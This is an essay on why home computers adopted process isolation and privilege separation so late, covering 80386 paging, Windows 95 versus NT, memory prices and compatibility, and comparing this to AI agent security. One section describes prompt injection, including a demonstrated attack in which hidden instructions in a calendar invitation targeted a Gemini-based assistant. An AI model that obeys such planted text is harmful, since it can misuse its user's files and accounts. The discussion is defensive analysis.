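# Why consumer computers adopted process isolation so late, and what that suggests about AI agents

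## What process isolation is and when it reached ordinary users

Process isolation uses hardware checks and operating-system rules to keep a fault or an attack in one running program from spreading to others on the same computer. Some large shared computers had the essentials in the 1960s. Intel put the necessary circuits on a personal-computer chip in 1982, but most home users did not have full isolation until they moved to Windows XP or Mac OS X, both released in 2001. Before that, a mistake in one program could crash everything else the user had open. The reasons for the delay matter again because people now run AI agents, programs that act on a computer with much of their user's authority. At least one writer has compared the current state of agent security to Windows 95.

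### How the hardware keeps programs apart

A process is a running program together with the memory and other resources the operating system has given it. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs with full control of the machine, from start-up to shutdown. Both are software running on the same processor, so a process able to execute every instruction the kernel can would be free to ignore the kernel's rules. *Kernel 2*, a set of Harvard lecture notes on operating systems, explains that isolation therefore needs help from the hardware.

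That help starts with two processor modes. The processor executes any instruction in privileged mode, but in unprivileged mode it rejects those that could reconfigure the machine, such as instructions that disable interrupts or load new protection tables. Intel's chips have four privilege levels, numbered from 0 (most privileged) to 3, and most systems use only 0 and 3. A process cannot make itself privileged. To read from the disk or do anything else that requires privilege, it executes an instruction that switches the processor to privileged mode and in the same step jumps to an entry point that the kernel fixed at start-up. If the process could choose the entry point, it could jump into the middle of kernel code and skip the checks at the beginning.

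Memory protection, the hardware checks that stop one process from reading or writing memory that is not its own, can be very simple. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) begins with a design in which one register holds the lowest address a program may use and the number of locations it may use from there. The hardware compares every memory reference with that range. Only a supervisor program, the forerunner of the kernel, may change the register.

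Later processors replace the single range with a page table. The addresses in a program are then virtual, and the processor translates each one into a physical address, a place in the memory chips, by way of tables that the kernel maintains. Intel's 80386 chip of 1985 has a plain version of the scheme, which its manual sets out under *Page Translation*. Memory comes in pages of 4,096 bytes. The processor splits a 32-bit address into three parts:

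- 10 bits select one of 1,024 entries in a page directory, which leads to a page table;
- 10 bits select one of 1,024 entries in that table, which leads to a page of physical memory;
- 12 bits select a byte within the page.

The product, 1,024 × 1,024 × 4,096, is 2^32 bytes, the chip's whole address range. Each entry also holds control bits. One marks the entry as valid, one can reserve the page for the kernel, and one can make it read-only to ordinary programs. When an access breaks these conditions, the processor raises a fault, which stops the instruction and switches to a kernel routine that may end the process. The CR3 register holds the location of the current directory. If the kernel gives each process its own directory and reloads CR3 whenever it switches processes, each process gets its own view of memory, in which other processes' private pages have no address.

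Suppose a user has a letter open in a word processor and a spreadsheet running beside it. A bug makes the spreadsheet miscalculate an address and store a number at address 500,000. Without memory protection, that is a physical address, and it happens to hold part of the letter. The processor writes the number, and nothing visible happens. Ten minutes later the user saves a letter with garbage in it, or the word processor crashes because of the damaged data, and the user blames the word processor. If the byte had belonged to the operating system, the whole machine might have frozen. *Protection*, another chapter of Intel's 80386 manual, explains that without protection checks, such an error stays hidden until the corrupted module misbehaves, and by then the cause is hard to find.

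On an 80386 with isolation switched on, the same bug cannot damage the letter. Since 500,000 = 122 × 4,096 + 288, the processor looks up directory entry 0 and then table entry 122 in the spreadsheet's own tables to find the page whose byte 288 it should write. If the kernel never gave the spreadsheet a page there, the entry is invalid, the write does not happen, and the kernel can close the spreadsheet. If it did, the number lands in the spreadsheet's own data and may spoil its sums. Memory protection confines the damage to the program with the bug, but it does not remove the bug or, in the second case, detect it.

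The processor makes these checks while it is forming the address, and Intel's engineers said they don't slow it down. Operating system designers were free to use the mechanisms or ignore them, according to *Why Protection?*, the manual's opening passage on the subject, so a computer could have all the hardware that isolation requires and still run without it. Page translation, for example, stays off until the operating system sets a particular bit, and even then the system may give all its programs the same page directory.

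### Accidents and the misuse of authority

Memory protection guards mostly against accidents, and Intel presented it that way. In the *Protection* chapter of the manual for its earlier 80286 chip, Intel recommends the feature as a way to shorten software development and improve quality. A malicious program seldom needs to write outside its own memory to do harm. It can delete a user's photographs by making an ordinary request to the kernel, which will carry it out because the user who started the program has the right to delete them.

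Privilege separation remedies that by giving different programs, or parts of a program, different levels of authority, so that most code runs with little. It follows from the principle of least privilege, which says a program should have only the authority its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle in 1975 and likened it to the military "need-to-know" rule. One way to apply it is a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. A sandbox is only as secure as the component that enforces it. Security engineers call a component a reference monitor if it checks every access, no program can bypass or alter it, and it is small enough for people to verify.

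Privilege separation depends on memory protection, because a program that can overwrite the kernel can give itself any authority. But a computer can keep programs out of each other's memory and still let each one do anything its user can do. Most home computers worked this way for years.

### From shared machines to home computers

Large computers needed isolation because strangers shared them. In 1950s batch processing, an operator fed in one programmer's job after another. According to Harvey Mudd College's *Foundational OS History*, a faulty job could overwrite the next program on the tape or damage the input and output routines the next job relied on. The programmer responsible was not in the room to fix the problem.

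Time-sharing, in which a computer switches rapidly among the programs of several people at terminals, made the need more pressing. In *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) listed memory protection first among the hardware problems. Their system at MIT served three people at typewriters and a fourth job in the background. It first ran on an IBM 709, where they kept only one user's program in memory at a time, partly to protect users from one another. MIT's next machine, an IBM 7090, had a modification that protected memory and intercepted any attempt by a user's program to start input or output itself. *A User Machine in a Time-Sharing System* describes a machine at Berkeley that by 1966 had both processor modes and a simple page map of eight registers, each translating one 2,048-word page of a program's memory. The designers of Multics, a large time-sharing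 system that MIT built with industrial partners, went on to separate privileges in hardware. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* describes processor mechanisms that limit a running program's access privileges.

Not all big machines were ahead, though. As late as 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder observed that many of the most widely used commercial batch systems, including an operating system for IBM's System/370, could not stop a determined user from reaching everything stored on them.

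Unix, the Bell Laboratories system from which Mac OS X and Linux take much of their design, began without protection. *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System* (Ritchie, 1980) describes how, in 1971, three typists from the patent department prepared patent applications all day on a PDP-11 minicomputer with no memory protection, while the developers tried to work on the same machine. Whenever the developers first ran a new program, they risked crashing the machine while the typists were using it. The trial still succeeded, and it persuaded management to buy one of the first PDP-11/45s, which offered memory-management hardware. In 1973 a rewritten kernel began to keep several programs in memory at once. The people who suffered the crashes at Bell Laboratories also wrote the operating system, whereas people with a computer at home did not write theirs.

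The IBM PC of 1981 used a chip with no memory protection. Intel's 80286, released in 1982, had a "protected mode" that offered four privilege levels and checked the limits of each block of memory. But existing programs needed the older mode, and software could return to it only by resetting the processor. The 80386 removed that obstacle in 1985, added page tables, and could run old programs inside protected compartments. IBM and Microsoft released OS/2, which used these hardware features, in 1987. Microsoft released Windows NT, a fully isolated system aimed mainly at businesses, in 1993. Home users got Windows 95 instead, which gave newer programs separate address spaces but left parts of the system's own memory open to them.

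Microsoft had been selling Windows NT, which isolated processes, for two years when it launched the unprotected Windows 95. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* reverses this order, presenting NT as Microsoft's answer to the insecurity of Windows 95. Microsoft already knew how to build isolation by 1995, so a lack of knowledge was not what held it back. In 2001 Microsoft merged its two lines in Windows XP, which was built on NT and sold for both home and office use. Apple released Mac OS X the same year, the first version of Mac OS to isolate the memory of its programs.

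### How long the delay lasted

Many people still lacked the protection years after XP went on sale. In November 2001, a few weeks after the launch, Windows 98 still accounted for about half of the operating systems in use on the web, according to Accountancy Age's *XP's fast start cannot top Win98* (2001). XP did not reach a third until late March 2003, taking three times as long as Windows 98 had, according to MediaPost's *XP's Adoption Rate Slower than Windows 98* (2003). Datamation's *Windows XP Rules Global OS Market* put XP at 34.73% and Windows 98 at 24.93% on 7 May 2003. Windows 98 was down to 10.99% by October 2004, according to Softpedia. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Controls 97 Percent of PCs* (2006) put XP at 86.8% in August 2006, with Windows 98 and its successor Windows Me at less than 4% between them.

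Windows 2000, another descendant of NT, also isolated its programs, so the share of computers with process isolation was always somewhat larger than XP's share. It probably passed one half between spring 2003 and autumn 2004. These counts come from different firms and combine office and home computers. Home computers likely reached one half later than the average because the NT line had been rare in homes.

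Privilege separation came later still. Windows Vista, released in 2007, ran most programs with reduced rights, even for an administrator, until the user approved an action in a dialog called a permission prompt. Vista had only 16.88% of the market in September 2010, according to TechPowerUp. Windows 7 kept the arrangement, and by August 2014 it had 50.3% of the market, according to a later TechPowerUp report.

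| Protection | Known in research | Present on consumer chips | Sold in a consumer product | On by default for most users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory protection | 1962 (MIT's time-sharing system); early 1970s (Unix) | 1982 (80286); 1985 (80386, with page tables) | 1987 (OS/2); 1993 (Windows NT, mainly for businesses); 1995 (Windows 95, partial); 2001 (Windows XP, Mac OS X) | 2003–04 (Windows XP) |
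| Privilege separation | By 1975 (Multics) | 1982 (80286, four levels) | 2001 (Windows XP, as optional limited accounts); 2007 (Windows Vista, by default) | By 2014 (Windows 7) |

The adoption lag is the time between a protection becoming available on consumer hardware and being on by default for most users. With 2004 as the end point, the lag for memory protection is 22 years from the 80286 and 19 from the 80386. The 19-year figure is fairer, because the 80286 gave home users no practical way to keep running old software under protection. Counting from MIT's system gives 42 years, but for the first twenty of them Intel had no PC chip that could have supported memory protection. Counting from Windows NT gives 11 years, which is how long the public waited after Microsoft had a finished product. Counting from XP gives 3, which mostly reflects how often people replace their computers.

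The gap to explain runs from 1985 to 2001, when chips could isolate programs but the systems most homes bought did not. A typical household waited less than those sixteen years, since few homes had an 80386 in 1985, the year Intel released it. For privilege separation, the lag is at most 32 years from the 80286 and at most 7 from Vista. The true figures are smaller, because Windows 7 and its successors must have passed a 50% share some time before August 2014.

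There are four main explanations for the delay. The hardware cost explanation is that an isolated system needed more memory and processing power than a home computer could offer at a price people would pay. The backward compatibility explanation is that existing programs relied on free access to the machine, so a new system that isolated programs could not have run software written for the old one. The market incentives explanation is that buyers chose a system for its software and its installed base (the machines, programs and users already committed to it). On this account, a system became more valuable to each user as more people used it or wrote software for it, and this network effect rewarded vendors for growing fast rather than for isolating programs well. The visible disasters explanation is that for a long time unprotected computers caused too little obvious harm for anyone to demand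 a change.

### Why AI agents bring the question back

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. A tool call is a request by the agent to run a command, open a file, fetch a page or use another service. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Second Thoughts describes an example that researchers demonstrated at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, in which a calendar invitation carried hidden instructions to an assistant running on Google's Gemini model.

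The comparison between AI agents and early PCs is about how much a program can access. On Windows 95 any program could do anything to any file, and Second Thoughts argues that agents are insecure for the same reason. Krebs on Security (2026) describes agents with access to their users' computers, files and online services, and warns that they blur the line between data and code. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, attributes part of the problem to the desktop itself, whose designers never really meant it to enforce strong boundaries between programs. The desktop already has memory protection, but in this case it lacks privilege separation. An agent on a current laptop runs in processes with their own page tables, so it cannot overwrite the word processor's memory. But if it runs with its user's full authority, it can open the user's letters, rewrite them and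 send them to a stranger.

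## The explanation from hardware cost

Isolation takes up memory and processor time, and home computers of the 1980s had little of either. The argument that isolation required too much hardware is strongest for the Macintosh, released in January 1984 with 128 KB of memory. Its Motorola 68000 processor had no memory-management unit, the circuit that translates and checks addresses, so Apple would have had to build one from extra chips. According to Hertzfeld, one of the machine's programmers, in *Monkey Lives*, the system took about 16 KB of the memory and the screen image another 22 KB, which left about 90 KB for applications. The word processor and the painting program barely fitted in that space.

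The Macintosh also had less to protect. It ran one application at a time, apart from small accessories such as a calculator, so a faulty program could not damage work open in another application. The program could still overwrite the system, but then the user restarted from a floppy disk and lost only the work in that program. *Memory Protection* (Every, 1999), a Macintosh enthusiast's defence of Apple's design, argues that protection would have made the first Macintosh slower, more expensive and harder to sell.

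### Movable blocks of memory

A program with 90 KB to work in had no space to waste. Programs request and release blocks of memory in no fixed order, so the free space becomes scattered between the blocks still in use. Suppose a program has filled 60 KB with three blocks of 20 KB each and then releases the first and the third. It has 40 KB free, but a request for a 30 KB block fails because neither gap is big enough.

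Apple's solution, described in its *Introduction to Memory Management*, was to let the system move blocks. A program refers to a relocatable block through a handle, which is the address of a master pointer. The master pointer is a 4-byte location that never moves and contains the block's current address. In the example, the system moves the middle block down by 20 KB, leaving a single free space of 40 KB, and writes the block's new address into its master pointer. The program's handle still works. If moving blocks does not free enough space, the system can discard any that the program has marked as expendable, such as a list of preferences that the program can reread from disk.

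A page table solves the same problem in hardware by making two separate gaps in memory look like one continuous run of addresses. But on the 80386, the tables take at least 8 KB for each isolated process, which would have filled 9% of the Macintosh's 90 KB. By comparison, Apple's system started each program with 64 master pointers, which take up 256 bytes.

This approach was economical, but nothing enforced its rules. If a program copied an address from a master pointer and wrote to that address after the block had moved, it overwrote whatever was now there. The stack, where a program keeps temporary data, could grow into the rest of the program's memory, and the system checked for this only about 60 times a second.

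Microsoft built something similar into the first version of Windows. Its designer, Steve Wood, modeled it on the 80286's protected mode, according to OS/2 Museum's *Win16 Memory Management*. But Windows had to run on the older 8086, which treated every address as valid, so Microsoft gave programmers a tool called Shaker that forced blocks of memory to move, in the hope of exposing hidden mistakes. OS/2 used the 80286's hardware to do the same memory management, which left less room for bugs.

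### What isolation costs in memory and time

Page tables are a small part of the extra memory that isolation requires. The kernel allocates memory in whole pages, so a process that needs 5 KB takes 8 KB. Private copies of data use more. Programs that use the same library can share its instructions, but isolated programs each need their own copy of any data the library changes. If that data takes 50 KB, five isolated programs need 250 KB for it, while unprotected programs could share a single 50 KB copy. Web browsers' memory use grew for the same reason years later, when they began to put sites in separate processes.

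The checks on each address take almost no time, as Intel said. The delays come from system calls and switches between processes. An unprotected program calls the system by jumping to its code, but a protected one has to switch the processor into privileged mode and back. When the kernel switches from one process's tables to another's, the 80386 discards its 32 cached address translations. The first access to each page after that needs two extra reads from the tables.

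Isolation also slows communication between programs. In a shared address space, a drawing program can give a 100 KB picture to a word processor by passing the 4-byte address where the picture starts. That address doesn't refer to the picture in another process's address space, so the kernel usually copies the picture, which takes time and leaves two copies in memory. The kernel can instead give both processes access to the same pages, but then a bug in one can corrupt the other's data. Every notes that operating system designers often gave up some protection for speed, and that Windows NT gave device drivers unrestricted access to memory.

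The trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report* estimated in July 1995 that NT ran 10 to 25% slower than Windows 95. Isolation probably accounted for only part of the slowdown, since the two systems differed in many other ways. *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers* (Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, 2000) found that the processor speed of new PCs rose by about 27% a year between 1976 and 1999, so little more than a year's progress would have made up even a 25% loss. The newsletter considered memory the biggest obstacle to NT's wider use.

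### The price of enough memory for Windows NT

Windows 3.1 needed at least 2 MB of memory, and Microsoft recommended 4 MB, according to Microsoft's *Why wasn't the Windows 95 shell prototyped on Windows NT?* (2012). Windows NT 3.1, released in July 1993, needed at least 12 MB, and Microsoft recommended 16 MB. The average new desktop in 1993 cost $2,527 and had 4 MB, according to data from Berndt and colleagues. That was too little memory for NT, but the desktop's 34 MHz processor and 168 MB disk met NT's minimums of a 25 MHz 80386 and 75 MB, as listed in Microsoft's *Recommended Hardware Configs. for Workstations and Servers*.

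NT arrived as memory prices were jumping. On July 4, 1993, an explosion destroyed a Japanese factory that made 60% of the world's supply of a resin used to encase memory chips, and buyers panicked. Tech Monitor reported that within about a week, distributors who had charged $33 for a 1 MB module were asking $65 to $72. Later that summer the average was $89 a megabyte, up from $39 four weeks earlier, according to the newspaper report *Real Chip Shortage or Just a Panic*.

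By May 2000 a buyer could get 128 MB of memory for $100, according to McCormick (2000), *When it comes to computer prices, the cost of components*. NT 5.0, which Microsoft sold as Windows 2000, had also grown. According to ITPro Today's *NT Server 5.0 Hardware Specifications*, Microsoft's guidelines for the server edition called for 64 MB in a basic machine, and the best performance might require 128 MB. The table uses 128 MB, a generous allowance for a home computer, together with the average PC price for 1999 and the standard memory size nearest to that year's average of 70 MB.

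| | 1993, before the price jump | 1993, after the price jump | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a megabyte | $39 | $89 | $0.78 |
| Memory for NT | 16 MB, $624 | 16 MB, $1,424 | 128 MB, $100 |
| Memory in a typical new PC | 4 MB, $156 | 4 MB, $356 | 64 MB, $50 |
| Extra memory for NT | 12 MB, $468 | 12 MB, $1,068 | 64 MB, $50 |
| Average price of a PC | $2,527 | $2,527 | $1,255 |
| Extra memory as a share of that price | 19% | 42% | 4% |

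The 4 MB in a typical PC of 1993 was also what Microsoft recommended for Windows 3.1, so the extra $468 is the cost of the difference between the two systems' memory needs. A buyer who settled for NT's minimum of 12 MB would have paid $312 extra at $39 a megabyte, or 12% of the price of the PC. In July 1994 Microprocessor Report also put the extra memory cost at several hundred dollars, on top of the $249 more that Microsoft charged for NT itself.

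These shares are probably too low for home buyers. The average from Berndt and colleagues uses list prices and weights every model equally, regardless of sales. In 1996 it was $2,593, while Miles (1998), in *Average PC price below $1,300*, gave monthly averages of $1,623 to $1,836 for desktops in American shops. If home buyers in 1993 also paid about a third less than the list average, the extra memory, at prices before the jump, would have made up 28% of what they spent.

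People at the time behaved as though the cost of hardware mattered. Loyola University cut back a plan to bring its 4,000 networked machines up to 8 MB, half of what Microsoft recommended for NT. Microsoft's own Windows 95 team mostly had 4 MB computers, and it chose not to develop the new desktop on NT partly because it would have had to triple the memory in most of them. A more optimistic columnist in Windows Magazine (1993) told readers that suitable hardware was becoming affordable and that many of them already had nearly enough to try NT, provided they had 12 MB. Few ordinary buyers had that much, since most new machines came with 4 MB.

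### Isolated systems that needed less

NT needed more memory than isolation alone requires, because it also included security features, support for several processors and a design that could be ported to other chips. Some earlier systems protected memory with far less RAM.

Apple's Lisa, an office computer released in 1983, used the same 68000 processor as the Macintosh but added memory-management circuits. It could run up to six tasks at once and control access to each block of memory, according to Datapro's *Apple Lisa* (1983). It came with 1 MB of memory and cost $9,995, whereas BYTE (1984) listed the Macintosh at $1,995 to $2,495. The Lisa's operating system alone needed at least 200 KB, more than the Macintosh's entire memory. So a 68000 computer could protect memory in 1983, but not at anything near the Macintosh's price.

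Most of the difference in price had other causes, though. The Lisa's price included six applications and a hard disk that Apple listed at $2,195. Memory also soon became cheaper. Tedium (2016) gives a price of $300 a megabyte in September 1985 and $133 in October 1987, before a shortage the following year. At the 1987 price, all of the Lisa's memory would have cost less than 5% as much as an average desktop.

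Xenix, Microsoft's text-based version of Unix, ran in the 80286's protected mode on PCs from the mid-1980s. Small businesses often connected several terminals to one machine, which spread the cost over several people. A household had one user and, usually, a collection of DOS programs that the 80286 could not run properly in protected mode. PCs of the period were therefore powerful enough to isolate programs, but only if their owners gave up the software and graphics that people bought home computers for.

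The strongest evidence against the cost explanation is that some operating systems used the protection hardware, which users had already paid for, but still did not isolate programs. Windows 3.1, released in 1992, ran only in protected mode, yet its programs shared one address space. Apple's System 7, released in 1991, could use the memory-management unit in suitable Macintoshes for virtual memory, which moves idle data to the disk, but it did not use the unit to stop applications from accessing each other's data. Even Windows 95, which partly isolated programs, could run in 4 MB of memory, a third of Windows NT's minimum.

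### How much of the delay cost explains

According to OS/2 Museum, nearly every PC in use before Windows 3.0 appeared in 1990 had an 8086 or an 80286. So for the 80386's first five years, most home computers lacked the hardware for page tables, whatever Microsoft or Apple chose to sell.

After that, the obstacle was memory. In October 1993, Microprocessor Report predicted that 16 MB would no longer seem a lot by perhaps 1996. *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Up Prices* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reported that a shortage early that year had raised chip prices to as much as 60% above existing contracts. The prediction still came true on time, as the memory in the average new desktop rose from 8.6 MB in 1995 to 17.3 MB in 1996. Around the start of 1997, Tech Monitor described a glut of memory chips and low prices.

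From 1996 on, cost is a poor explanation. The average new desktop had 53 MB of memory in 1998, more than three times the 16 MB that Microsoft had recommended for the first version of Windows NT, yet Microsoft launched Windows 98 for the home that year. Cost can therefore explain at most eleven of the sixteen years from 1985 to 2001, or about 70%. A stricter count would stop in 1991 or 1992, when System 7 and Windows 3.1 were using the hardware without isolating programs, and would give six or seven years, or about 40%. The higher figure fits buyers better, because they had to choose among the systems on sale, while the lower one fits the vendors, who decided what those systems would do.

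Adoption followed the fall in memory prices only loosely. Microsoft shipped about 500,000 copies of NT in its first year, compared with some 25 million copies of ordinary Windows. In 1995, large companies were showing the most interest in NT, and forecasters expected 4 million copies in 1996 and 9 million in 1997. The price of a megabyte of memory fell about fiftyfold between the summer of 1993 and May 2000, but homes did not adopt NT, and Microsoft still had no version of it for home users.

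Microprocessor Report had suggested a reason in October 1993. It said people might pay for the extra memory if NT gave them enough in return, but NT ran their existing Windows programs more slowly, and few programs written for NT itself were available.

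## The explanation from backward compatibility

Windows NT ran most old programs, though slowly, while protecting the rest of the system from their errors. Nobody managed this on the 80286, because of how people had written DOS programs.

### DOS programs on the 80286

*The 640 K Barrier*, a history of memory on the PC, counts just 27 system functions in DOS, most of them for disks and files. Programmers controlled the hardware directly for nearly everything else. This did little harm while the computer ran one program at a time.

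Suppose a DOS word processor puts a character on the screen. On the 8086, a program specifies a memory address with two numbers, a segment and an offset, and the processor multiplies the segment by 16 and adds the offset. The text on a color screen starts at segment 47,104, which is address 753,664, so the program loads 47,104 into a segment register and writes the character there. In the 80286's protected mode, the same register holds a selector, the number of an entry in a table that the operating system maintains. The lowest three bits of a selector have other uses, so the processor treats 47,104 as a reference to entry 5,888. That entry is probably empty, so the processor raises a fault and the character never appears.

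An operating system could put the screen's address in entry 5,888. But it couldn't set up the table in advance for every other segment number, because DOS programs did arithmetic with them. On an 8086, adding 4,096 to a segment number points a program 64 KB higher in memory. In protected mode, the same addition selects an entry 512 places further along the table, which might describe any block of memory or none, so publishers would have had to rewrite their programs.

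Intel's solution was real mode, in which the 80286 behaves like a fast 8086 and protects nothing. OS/2 Museum's *DOS Memory, Managers & Extenders, Part I* notes that Intel did not design the chip with DOS in mind. Its engineers expected a computer to enter protected mode soon after start-up and stay there, so they provided no way to return to real mode. IBM's PC/AT of 1984 included a circuit that reset the processor into real mode without disturbing the memory. Gordon Letwin of Microsoft compared this to "turning off the car to change gears." DOS used this reset mostly to keep a virtual disk in the extra memory. According to *The 640 K Barrier*, at least 95% of PC/ATs and similar machines ran below their potential because of DOS.

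The industry put its effort into extending DOS. In 1985 Intel, Microsoft and Lotus, which made the leading spreadsheet, agreed on a way to add memory without leaving real mode. The memory sat on a separate board, and a program could access four 16 KB pieces of it at a time through an unused range in the first megabyte of addresses. Bill Gates called the scheme garbage but backed it. It worked on older PCs, so publishers could sell bigger DOS programs to everyone. Any successor to DOS would then have to run those programs too.

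In August 1985, IBM and Microsoft agreed to build a successor to DOS. *Doing Windows, Part 4* describes their argument over which chip it should require. Gates wanted the new 80386, but IBM refused to abandon customers who had just bought a PC/AT, which used the older 80286. OS/2 therefore had to run on the 80286, where it could run only one DOS program at a time, in real mode and in the first megabyte of memory. While that program was running, the hardware protection was off, and a bug in the program could freeze the whole machine.

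IBM expected the problem to disappear as publishers converted their programs to OS/2, but few did. By 1990, OS/2 had 1% of the installed base in the United States and DOS had 66%. Poor compatibility was only part of the reason. OS/2 went on sale in December 1987 without a graphical interface. The version that added one, released ten months later, needed at least 2.5 MB of memory and lacked drivers for many common printers.

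### Separate machines for DOS, shared memory for Windows

Intel had asked Microsoft and others what they wanted from the 80386, and it gave the chip a virtual 8086 mode. In this mode the processor still multiplies the segment by 16 and adds the offset, so arithmetic on segments works as before. It then passes the result through the page tables. The word processor's screen address, 753,664, is the first byte of page 184. The kernel can map that page to the real screen or to ordinary memory whose contents it later copies into a window. If the program tries to switch off interrupts, the processor can raise a fault so that the kernel can imitate the effect. Each DOS program gets its own megabyte of memory and runs as if it had the computer to itself.

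Windows 3.0, released in May 1990, used this mode on the 80386. Pietrek recalled in *Happy 10th Anniversary, Windows* that a badly behaved DOS program could then rarely bring down the whole system. On an 80286, Windows 3.0 had to switch to real mode to run DOS programs, and if one crashed, the user also lost everything open in Windows.

Microsoft could now isolate DOS programs, but programs written for Windows all ran in one address space. The processor caught some of their mistakes, such as when a program requested a 6 KB block and then tried to read 7 KB into it. But any program that had a valid selector could use the memory it referred to, even if another program had requested that memory. Programmers found this convenient because two programs could share data without any preparation, and a library could alter the code of other running programs to intercept their requests to the system.

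Software like this would break if Microsoft isolated programs from one another. The compatibility problem had therefore moved from DOS to Windows, and it grew as Windows became popular. Although the hardware had supported isolation all along, anyone who wanted to isolate programs in 1995 had to deal with five years of Windows software that wasn't designed for it.

### Four stray writes in Windows 95

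Windows 95 had to run DOS programs, 16-bit programs written for earlier versions of Windows, and new 32-bit programs. Microsoft's *Overview of the Windows 95 Virtual Address Space Layout* describes how the system divided its 4 GB of virtual addresses into four regions.

| Addresses | Contents | What a 32-bit program could write there, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 MB | The current DOS machine, old device drivers | Nothing |
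| 4 MB–2 GB | The 32-bit program now running | Its own memory |
| 2–3 GB | All 16-bit programs, 16-bit parts of Windows, shared system libraries, files mapped into memory | Anything |
| 3–4 GB | The core of the system and its newer device drivers | Nothing |

Suppose the spreadsheet with the faulty calculation is now a 32-bit program, and a letter is again open in the word processor. As before, the spreadsheet tries to write to address 500,000, which is in the lowest region. According to Microsoft's *Why is 0x00400000 the default base address for an executable?* (2014), the processor would reject the write because Windows 95 gave 32-bit programs a data segment that excluded everything below 4 MB.

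Schulman, whose book *Unauthorized Windows 95* had challenged Microsoft's description of the system, tested this with a small 32-bit program that filled a chosen stretch of memory with zeros. Windows 95 blocked the program from the first 64 KB, but the whole system crashed at once when he aimed it at the next 64 KB. He found that most of the first megabyte was open to every 32-bit program, including file-system buffers and parts of Windows itself. The crash is better evidence than a description of the design, at least for the version he tested, so the spreadsheet's number probably does land in memory that doesn't belong to the spreadsheet. It may still do no visible harm, since it is only one number and Schulman's program wiped out 64 KB.

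If the address is 5,000,000, the write falls in the private region, where Windows 95 behaves like a fully isolated system and the spreadsheet can damage only its own data.

A write to address 2,500,000,000 lands in the shared region, where all programs use the same pages. If the word processor is an old 16-bit program, the letter is somewhere in this region and the spreadsheet can ruin it, just as it could on a machine with no protection. The write might instead damage the data that Windows uses to manage its windows, which Pietrek warned could crash the whole system. Replacing the word processor with a 32-bit version made the letter safer but did not reduce the risk of such a crash.

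The last address, 3,500,000,000, belongs to the system. Microsoft's overview describes this region as reserved for code at the processor's highest privilege level. But Schulman wrote another program that read each location in all 4 GB and tried to write the same value back. It could write to device drivers, the code that managed memory, the page directory, and parts of the file cache, which holds data on its way to and from the disk. An error in the page directory could undo the separation between programs, and one in the file cache could permanently damage a file without causing a crash.

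Schulman found a total of 25 to 60 MB of system memory that any 32-bit program could overwrite, roughly 1% of the address space. He also tried a million writes to random addresses on each system. On Windows 95, about 5,000 succeeded with one DOS window open and 10,700 with six, compared with about 1,400 on OS/2 and 50 on Windows NT. These figures measure how much of the address space was writable, not how likely a bug was to do damage. Real bugs often write near address zero, which Windows 95 did guard, or just past the end of a program's own data. Still, Windows 95 left at least 100 times as much memory exposed as NT.

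DOS programs were also less isolated than Microsoft claimed. A one-line command typed in a DOS window crashed all of Windows 95 by filling the lowest 64 KB of memory with zeros. The separate DOS virtual machines shared the memory that DOS and its drivers had taken before Windows started, and Windows still depended on that memory.

### Which gaps compatibility explains

Compatibility explains the shared memory region well. Microsoft had kept much of its 16-bit code for managing windows so that old programs would still work, and new programs used the same code. It ran with the privileges of whichever program called it. When a spreadsheet opened a window, this code updated the system's list of windows from inside the spreadsheet's process. The processor could not distinguish that update from a write caused by a bug in the spreadsheet, so every program had to be able to write to the list.

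The lowest region has a similar history. Virtual 8086 mode requires the current DOS machine to occupy the first megabyte of addresses, and Windows 95 still sent some of its work through DOS-era code. Microsoft left the DOS machine in place while Windows programs were running, to avoid changing the page tables each time Windows used that code. In an earlier version of Windows, it had rounded the region up to 4 MB, the amount covered by one page directory entry, so that the kernel could switch between DOS machines by changing little more than that entry.

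The unprotected parts of the system's own memory region are harder to excuse. Old programs had no obvious need to write to the page directory or the file cache, and Microsoft could have used the 80386's page tables to reserve both for the kernel. Schulman thought Microsoft had chosen the layout largely for its own developers' convenience. If so, Windows 95 left some memory unprotected for reasons other than compatibility or saving memory.

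### Windows NT and the merger of 2001

Windows NT was stricter. It ran old Windows programs inside NTVDM, which the rest of the system treated as an ordinary process. By default the old programs shared one such process and could still damage each other, so the letter in a 16-bit word processor was no safer from a 16-bit spreadsheet than on Windows 3.1. But a stray write in that process could not reach 32-bit programs or NT itself.

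Some old software didn't work on NT, which would not let a DOS program take control of the hardware and could not use device drivers written for DOS. Windows 95 allowed both. It loaded old drivers as it started, and Microsoft's *Windows 95 Architecture Components* describes a special mode that gave the entire machine to a single DOS program. Few programs needed this mode, but many of the programs that were hard to support were games. The Old New Thing's *How to Ensure that Your Program Does Not Run Under windows 95* is by a Microsoft programmer who spent much of the project getting DOS programs, particularly games, to work. A family with a shelf of games and an old scanner could lose a good deal by moving to NT, while an office that used a word processor and a database lost little.

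NT had run old programs inside protected processes since 1993, so the merger of the two lines in 2001 did not depend on removing a technical barrier. Between those years, the price of memory fell and the software people owned changed. Windows 95 had given publishers a reason to write 32-bit programs, and the same programs could usually run on NT. Microsoft's programming tools set programs to load at the 4 MB address by default, because that was the lowest address that worked on both systems.

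Six years of new programs could therefore run under isolation, although most of their users were still running Windows 95 or 98. A household that moved to Windows XP in 2001 lost the use of some DOS games and old devices, but fewer than it would have lost a few years earlier. Windows 95 probably delayed isolation by making the unprotected line of Windows more attractive, but it also led developers to write the software that made the later change bearable.

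### Macintosh programs and Copland

Apple designed both the Macintosh and its operating system, so it could have changed the two together. But thousands of programs came from other companies, and they relied on shared memory as heavily as Windows programs did. They used system variables stored at fixed low addresses. They also called the Toolbox, Apple's library for windows, menus and drawing, which worked directly on data inside each program's own block of memory. Many users had also installed extensions, which altered the Toolbox for every program. Firefox's add-ons later caused Mozilla similar trouble.

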